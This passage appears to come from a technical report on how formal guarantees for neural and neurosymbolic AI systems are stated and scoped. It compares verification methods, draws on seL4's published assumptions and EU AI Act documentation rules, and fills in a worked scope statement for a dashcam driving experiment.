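The constant k is also a problem. Floridi states that it is less than 1, but the length of a program is a whole number of bits, so any scope above zero is at least 1. No system with a scope above zero could then have perfect certainty. That would exclude Coq, a proof assistant that Floridi gives as an example of high certainty and low scope. The only way to avoid this is to say that Coq isn't "sufficiently expressive", a phrase he doesn't define precisely.

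Messina suggested replacing Kolmogorov complexity with Shannon information, which depends on how many inputs are possible and how likely each one is. Floridi agrees that this would be preferable but leaves the idea to Messina. The change would solve the problem with the photographs, but sorting would then be a clear counterexample, because programmers can prove that a sorting program works for every list, and random lists can contain any amount of information. The theorem that no program can verify every other program doesn't rule out such a proof.

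The methods in the earlier chapters support the informal idea only in part. Masking guarantees the form of a language model's finished output for every prompt, so a proof can cover a wide range of inputs when the property is weak. The proof for shields covers a stronger property, but only for environments that fit the shield's model. Conformal prediction gives a set of labels that includes the correct one for new images from the same source, but it allows a fixed share of misses.

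None of these methods proves that a system's statements about the world are correct for unrestricted inputs. One obstacle is the number of inputs, and another is the lack of a formal definition of what the statements mean. Nobody can define "red light" in terms of pixel values, whereas the correct output of a sorting program has a short formal definition. A description of the trade-off that covered these cases would have to include the strength of the property and the assumptions as well as the range of inputs.

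Floridi's practical advice doesn't depend on his formula. He recommends placing a small verified core inside a larger learned system, which is close to the Simplex design. He also suggests that evaluators report coverage and confidence as a pair instead of as a single score.

### The methods side by side

In the table, "exponentially" describes the worst case, which may not arise in particular problems. The strength of each guarantee depends on the assumptions discussed in the previous chapter.

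| Method | Strength | Scope | When the cost arises | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled circuit | Exact probability, given the network's outputs | One query | Mostly once, at compilation | Exponentially with the number of symbols |
| Search with running bounds | Certified probability bounds | One query | Every query | Exponentially for an exact answer, but the user can stop early |
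| Branch and bound | Proof | Small changes to one input | Every certified input | Exponentially with the number of undecided ReLU units |
| Interval propagation | Proof or "unknown" | Small changes to one input | Every certified input | In proportion to the size of the network and circuit |
| Training penalty | Measured rate | Inputs like those tested | Every training step | With the size of the circuit or, for fuzzy logic, the length of the rule |
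| Constrained output layer | Proof | Output symbols, for every input | At compilation, then a little for every output | With the size of the circuit, which can be exponential |
| Token masking | Proof | Form of finished texts, for every prompt | Every token | With the length of the text and the complexity of the grammar |
| Worst-case shield | Proof | Every run that fits the environment model | Mostly before use | Exponentially with the number of moving objects |
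| Solver check of translated text | Proof for the formula, measured rate for the text | One answer | Rule review once, translation for every answer | Review grows with the number of rules, solving can grow exponentially |
| Proof search and checking | Proof | One formal statement | Once per statement | Search has no limit, checking grows with the proof |
| Testing without a failure | Statistical | Inputs from the tested source | Before use, and again for every new version | About 3 divided by the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
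| Conformal prediction | Statistical | Average over inputs from the calibration source | Mostly once, at calibration | At least about 1 labelled example divided by the miss rate |

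## How to report the scope of a guarantee

An entry such as "small changes to one input" is enough for comparing methods in a table, but nobody can decide from it whether to rely on a particular result. Mättas and colleagues put four questions to every formal claim in their survey:

1. Which property do the developers specify, and how do they formalise it?
2. What do they assume about the environment and about possible attackers?
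3. Which components does the method verify or constrain?
4. What are the limits of the method, such as an incomplete solver, an approximation or an uncertified heuristic?

The conclusion repeats the list but replaces covered components with covered inputs. Readers need to know both. If they are told only that a driving certificate covers two networks and a circuit, they may assume that it holds for every image. They may also assume that it includes the brakes if they are told only that it covers one frame.

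### Labels for the evidence

Mättas and colleagues also label the evidence behind each claim. The examples in the table apply their labels to the driving experiment of Manginas and colleagues.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | An experiment with a stated task, dataset and measure supports the claim | The object detector's accuracy of 97.2 per cent |
| Formal/scoped | A theorem, checked property or certificate supports the claim under explicit assumptions | The certificate for one dashcam frame |
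| Claimed | The researchers assert it without measuring or proving it | The work paves the way for safe deployment in critical domains |
| Not evaluated | The researchers did not examine the question, so readers should infer nothing | Whether the result survives visible camera noise |

These labels are coarser than the four strengths of guarantee in the first chapter. "Formal/scoped" covers both a proof and a certified probability bound, and "measured" covers both a statistical statement with a confidence level and a bare rate. But the four strengths don't cover claims without evidence or questions that nobody examined, so a report can use the four strengths and add "claimed" and "not evaluated". "Not evaluated" is especially useful because, if an entry is blank, readers tend to assume what they hope is true.

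The survey also has a rule against presenting mitigation as a guarantee. Mättas and colleagues call a system "bounded" or "hardened" if it has only measured evidence. For example, a training penalty that reduces violations from 10 to 1 per cent in tests would still be a mitigation. "Hardened" is the better word, because "bounded" suggests a proven limit.

They apply the rule too broadly when they call enforcement at the time of use mitigation rather than a guarantee. Their own reliability table uses the formal label five times for papers in this group. Token masks and worst-case shields do give guarantees within their stated scope. The label should depend on the evidence for a particular property, not on the family of methods.

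### What other reviews recommend

Renkhoff and colleagues distinguish verification from validation, terms that people often use interchangeably. Verification checks a design and its implementation against specified requirements, while validation checks whether the system does what people need it to do. A car that always brakes would pass verification against the driving rule but fail validation because it couldn't take anyone anywhere. Readers therefore learn little from the word "verified" unless they know the requirement.

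*Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano's July 2026 review of 273 studies, recommends that researchers report how often a system satisfies its constraints alongside its accuracy, and describe precisely which symbolic assumptions they made and which rules they used in training. It also recommends studies with users or auditors for high-stakes systems, and new benchmarks that include background knowledge in machine-readable form. The review is about explanations rather than proofs, but its advice to state whether an explanation is local or global applies equally to a certificate.

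Stan and colleagues advise developers to inject rules during training when a property must hold "by construction". This works if the developers change the architecture, for example by allowing only positive weights so that a larger input can never lower the output, but not if they only add a penalty to the training objective. If a report mentions only "training-time constraints", readers can't tell whether the property is guaranteed or merely encouraged.

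Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* that common governance standards check whether an organisation has a risk-management process, not whether its system's decisions are right. They want auditors to be able to verify a system against its rules, trace how it reached a decision, and correct it without full retraining. Tracing and correction matter for reporting scope because a decision log shows which rule and model version were in use, and correcting a rule can invalidate a proof about the old one.

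Guo and colleagues' account of verification would benefit from a scope statement. They write that a verifier can guarantee that an aircraft collision avoidance system will issue a turn command "across all possible input scenarios". Each property in the ACAS Xu benchmark covers a stated region of five numerical inputs, for particular networks. The properties do not cover faulty sensors or a pilot who ignores the command.

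### The published assumptions of seL4

Ordinary software offers a good model for reporting scope. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, which controls what each program can access. Its developers proved that the C code implements a formal specification. The original paper (Klein, 2009) states the scope of this proof in one sentence, which lists the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware as assumptions and ends "we prove everything else".

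The seL4 project now publishes a longer account, *What the Proofs Assume*. The table lists some of the assumptions, each with an analogy from the driving experiment.

| Assumption in seL4 | What users have to trust | Analogy in the driving experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on ARM processors | The software that resizes images before the networks read them |
| Boot code is correct | About 1,200 lines | The program that loads the networks' weights |
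| Hardware works as modelled | The processor, within its operating conditions | The processor's rounding |
| Other devices don't overwrite memory | Every device that can access memory directly, and its driver | Other software in the car that could override a command to brake |
| The model includes every channel through which secrets can leak | Nothing leaks through timing, which the proof doesn't cover | The permitted pixel changes include every disturbance of the image |

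The developers are unusually candid in this list. They state that the last assumption is false, and explain that this affects only the proof of confidentiality, not the proof that the code is correct. They also say that virtual memory has less assurance, because people had to work out which conditions to prove and might have missed one. They specify which processor configurations each proof covers. The list has also become shorter for some processors. In 2009, users had to trust the compiler, but an automatic tool now checks the compiled program on those processors.

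A theorem prover helps keep the list of assumptions complete. According to *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on the project's forum, the prover starts from every entry point of the kernel and follows every function call. If any function lacks both a proof and an explicit assumption, the whole proof fails. Neurosymbolic verifiers have no comparable check for the system around a network. If nobody mentions that the camera software resizes images, the verifier still certifies the network.

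Even seL4's prover can't detect assumptions about the physical world that are missing from the model. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018), a paper on what proofs about software deliver, gives the example of row-hammer attacks, in which a program reads some memory cells so often that neighbouring ones change. Formal models usually assume that a cell changes only when a program writes to it. Such an attack can break the real system without refuting the proof, which is about the model.

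The seL4 developers stress that assumptions are not defects, since a clear list of them reduces what must be checked from thousands of lines of code to a few small pieces. The list helps less for neurosymbolic systems, where a one-line assumption such as "the symbol 'red light' is true exactly when there is a red light" covers most of what can go wrong in perception. Such an assumption is still worth listing, because testers then know what to measure.

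### Standards and European law

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, describes how to choose, apply and manage formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It can help a team specify a robustness property and the set of inputs it applies to. Because the standard is about neural networks, a team that uses it for the object detector and the action selector still has to explain the rule, the circuit and the meaning of the symbols.

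The EU's AI Act will require technical documentation for high-risk systems. The Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for most such systems. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

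Annex IV of the Act sets out the contents of the documentation. Among other things, the provider has to describe:

- the system's intended purpose, its version and how its components fit together
- the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
- the computing resources used to develop, train, test and validate the system
- the validation and testing procedures, the measures of accuracy and robustness, and signed and dated test reports
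- the system's limitations and foreseeable unintended outcomes
- relevant changes during the system's lifetime, and the standards applied

Annex IV doesn't mention formal verification. A provider that relies on a proof would have to document it as part of validation, and the headings on assumptions and limitations give an authority good reason to ask about the proof's scope. But the list doesn't specifically require the provider to state which inputs the proof covers or how many cases the verifier left undecided. A provider could fill in every heading and still write "formally verified" without stating which property was proved.

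The driving system would mostly fall outside these duties because the Act leaves motor vehicles to the EU's separate vehicle-approval laws. The Act requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts new rules under those laws.

### Where a proof fits in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. No single certificate can show this for a car, so engineers divide the main claim into smaller claims, attach evidence to each, and argue that the smaller claims together imply the main one.

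Suppose the main claim is that a car travelling at up to 18 metres per second stops at red lights in daylight. With the distances from the chapter on assumptions, the argument might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| The detector reports every red light by the time the car is 45 metres from the stop line | Tests on independent drives |
| Once the detector reports a red light, the action selector chooses to brake | Proofs around selected images, and tests on others |
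| The car stops within 41.4 metres of the report, including reaction time | Track tests |
| The car recognises when it is no longer in daylight | Tests of a monitor |

A robustness certificate belongs in the second row and supports only part of that claim. The driving certificates of Manginas and colleagues would not establish even that part, because they concern the rule's probability rather than the car's action. Setting out the argument makes this kind of mismatch easier to see.

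An assurance case can also create false confidence. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. A safety case for this type of aircraft had recently been completed. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review (2009), found that it had missed the main dangers and that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The contractor had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified" without making this clear to its customer. The customer would have found it hard to overlook a count of unresolved hazards on the first page.

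### A scope statement

The table combines the recommendations from these sources into one statement. Items marked "Synthesis" address problems described in earlier chapters, but no source above recommends them in this form.

| Item | What to report | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The requirement in words and in formal notation | Formal property from Mättas and colleagues, the pairing with plain words is synthesis |
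| Inputs | The exact set that the guarantee covers, and how the researchers selected examples | Covered inputs from Mättas and colleagues, selection is synthesis |
| Components | What the guarantee covers and what it leaves out | Mättas and colleagues, with the exclusions modelled on seL4 |
| Environment | Assumptions about the surroundings, hardware and attackers | Mättas and colleagues, seL4 |
| Symbols | What each symbol means, how the symbols depend on each other, and evidence that they match the world | Symbolic assumptions from Stan and colleagues, the evidence is synthesis |
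| Tool | Method and its limits, program, version and number format | Limits from Mättas and colleagues, the rest is synthesis |
| Strength | Proof, certified probability bound, statistical statement or measured rate, with "claimed" or "not evaluated" where they apply | Last two labels from Mättas and colleagues, the combination is synthesis |
| Results | Numbers of cases proved, disproved, undecided and timed out | Synthesis |
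| Computing budget | Hardware, threads, time limit and total time | Synthesis (Annex IV asks about computing resources in general) |
| Expiry | Changes after which someone must repeat the verification | Synthesis |

The expiry item needs to identify what the verifier analysed. Developers can do this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the weights, the rule and the compiled circuit. A hash is a short string that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the files, so users can check that the deployed files are the ones the proof covers. Mättas and colleagues recommend recording similar hashes in a working system's audit log for every symbolic object that one component passes to another. They also recommend updating the rules and the model in separate releases, so that investigators can tell which one caused a change in behaviour.

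### The driving experiment, filled in

The statement below is for the smallest pixel change that Manginas and colleagues tested. They don't give the number of test frames, but all five of their published percentages are consistent with 628, which is a fifth of their 3,143 frames, rounded down. If there were 628 test frames, a certified share of 96.82 per cent is 608 frames.

| Item | Scope of the result |
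|---|---|
| Property in words | The computed probability that the driving rule holds stays above 0.5 |
| Property in notation | For every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 0.00001: (1 − car(x′)) × (1 − red(x′)) × accelerate(x′) + brake(x′) > 0.5 |
| Inputs | The neighbourhoods of 608 test frames x, taken from 22 dashcam videos at two-second intervals. The researchers kept only frames that fitted the rule |
| Components covered | Two networks of six layers each, and the circuit for the rule |
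| Components left out | Camera, image preparation, the program that turns probabilities into an action, brakes |
| Environment | No input value changes by more than 0.00001. The experiment has no model of traffic or of the car's motion |
| Symbols | "Brake" and "accelerate" are the two outcomes of one choice, and the other symbols are independent given the image. Measured accuracy is 97.2 per cent for the detector and 96.3 per cent for the action selector |
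| Tool | Interval propagation in auto_LiRPA, version not stated. The method is incomplete, and the paper doesn't discuss rounding |
| Strength | A proof for each of the 608 frames. The share of 96.82 per cent is a measured rate |
| Results | 608 frames proved and 20 not proved. The paper doesn't separate violations from undecided cases and reports no timeouts |
| Computing budget | 0.091 seconds per frame, or about 57 seconds for all 628. The paper states no time limit for this experiment |
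| Expiry | New or compressed weights, a new rule, or a change in how software scales or resizes the images |

Some of the 20 frames without a proof may be real violations rather than cases where the limits were too loose. The action selector chose wrongly on 3.7 per cent of test images, or about 23 frames. If it chose to accelerate at a red light on some of them, the detector probably still identified the light, and the rule's probability would be low even without any change to the image. The researchers could check this in seconds by running both networks on the 20 original frames.

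The share of inputs certified may also depend on how the test set was chosen. Manginas and colleagues describe splitting the selected frames, not the videos, into training and test sets. If they split the frames at random, many test frames are within seconds of a training frame, and the share certified on a new video could be lower.

Someone might summarise the experiment as "The system is verified safe". The evidence supports this instead:

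*For 608 of 628 test frames, a verifier showed that changing each input value by up to 0.00001 cannot reduce the computed probability of obeying the driving rule to 50 per cent or less, provided that rounding errors are negligible. It did not settle the other 20 frames. The result does not show that the networks recognise red lights or that a car would brake for one.*

The new version is much longer, but each addition supplies a detail that "verified safe" leaves out. If there is room for only one sentence, the first is the one to keep, because it contains the property, the size of the change and the number of frames. The new version doesn't use the word "safe" because it belongs in the main claim of an assurance case, and this experiment supplies only a small part of the evidence for that claim.

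### The burden on authors

Such a statement need not take much extra work. For the driving experiment, the researchers already had most of the missing facts: the version of the tool, the number of test frames and the outcome for each one. A verifier could write these to a file automatically, along with its settings and running times. The international verification competition already collects the outcome of every problem in a standard form.

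Finding the hidden assumptions in a formal model takes far more work. Murray and van Oorschot examine a proof that programs on an ARM processor can't leak information to each other. The proof uses a processor model about 7,000 lines long. Where the processor's manual leaves a value unknown, the real value may vary over time, but the model uses a fixed constant. Somebody could use this model to prove that an instruction always returns the same unknown value, which may be false on a real processor.

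Murray and van Oorschot think that this discrepancy probably doesn't matter for the proof about leaks. Authors therefore don't need to list every simplification in a model, only those that could change the result for the property they are proving. They will still miss some. Writing "not evaluated" for a known gap takes almost no time and is more honest than leaving it out.

Candid reporting can also put authors at a disadvantage. A paper that lists 20 undecided frames may look weaker than one that reports only a percentage. Individual authors can't solve this, but journals and competitions can by requiring everyone to report the same items.

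### Helping attackers

An attacker can use a list of assumptions to decide where to look. Klein makes this point about seL4's assumptions in an explanation for a general audience, which Murray and van Oorschot quote. He still presents the proof as a major advance, because defenders, too, no longer have to consider 7,500 lines of C code.

Most items in a scope statement give an attacker little advantage. Anyone who can submit images to the driving system can discover that it fails under larger changes, whether or not the developers publish the limit of 0.00001. Row-hammer exploits an assumption that was never stated in many models. Secrecy also harms defenders. If the developers don't disclose the verifier's version, users can't tell whether a newly discovered bug affects their certificate.

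The objection is stronger for details that someone could use directly to cause a failure, such as an image that makes a deployed car accelerate at a red light. Developers can publish the number of such counterexamples and give the images only to the manufacturer and the authorities until the fault is fixed. Similarly, under the AI Act, providers keep technical documentation for the authorities, which have a duty of confidentiality, and don't have to publish it.

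### Readers who ignore the caveats

The case of seL4 suggests that even a careful list of assumptions may not reach many readers. Murray and van Oorschot compare such lists to the small print in an insurance policy. In February 2018, they found that Google listed over 8,300 pages mentioning seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable", "hack-proof" or "bug free", even though the second result in a search for "seL4 proofs" was a page by the project explaining why the proofs do not guarantee this.

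The page count is weak evidence of how many people misunderstood, because Google's totals are estimates and would include a page that warns "seL4 is not unhackable". Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in formal verification, provides better evidence of the difficulty. He reported that he needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. Most users of a certified system will never spend that long, so publishing the formal statement alone isn't enough.

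People mean different things by "secure". Murray and van Oorschot distinguish resistance to the attacks that actually occur over some period, resistance to all possible attacks, and resistance to attackers with specified abilities. Researchers usually prove the third, but many other readers take "proven secure" to cover all possible attacks. "Robust" is also ambiguous. In the driving experiment it covers only tiny changes to pixel values, but a driver might take it to mean that the car copes with rain.

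It is best to put the most important limits of a guarantee in the main claim. Readers who see only "608 of 628 test frames" and "up to 0.00001" can tell that the guarantee is narrow, but "verified safe" alone would mislead them. This conclusion is based on the wording of the claims and doesn't prove that people will understand them. Stan and colleagues found few studies with human participants among the 273 they reviewed.

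Researchers could test the format by randomly giving engineers, regulators and members of the public either the usual abstract of a verification paper or the same abstract with a scope statement. They could then ask whether the result shows that the car will brake at a red light. If as many people answer "yes" with the statement as without it, the format needs to change.
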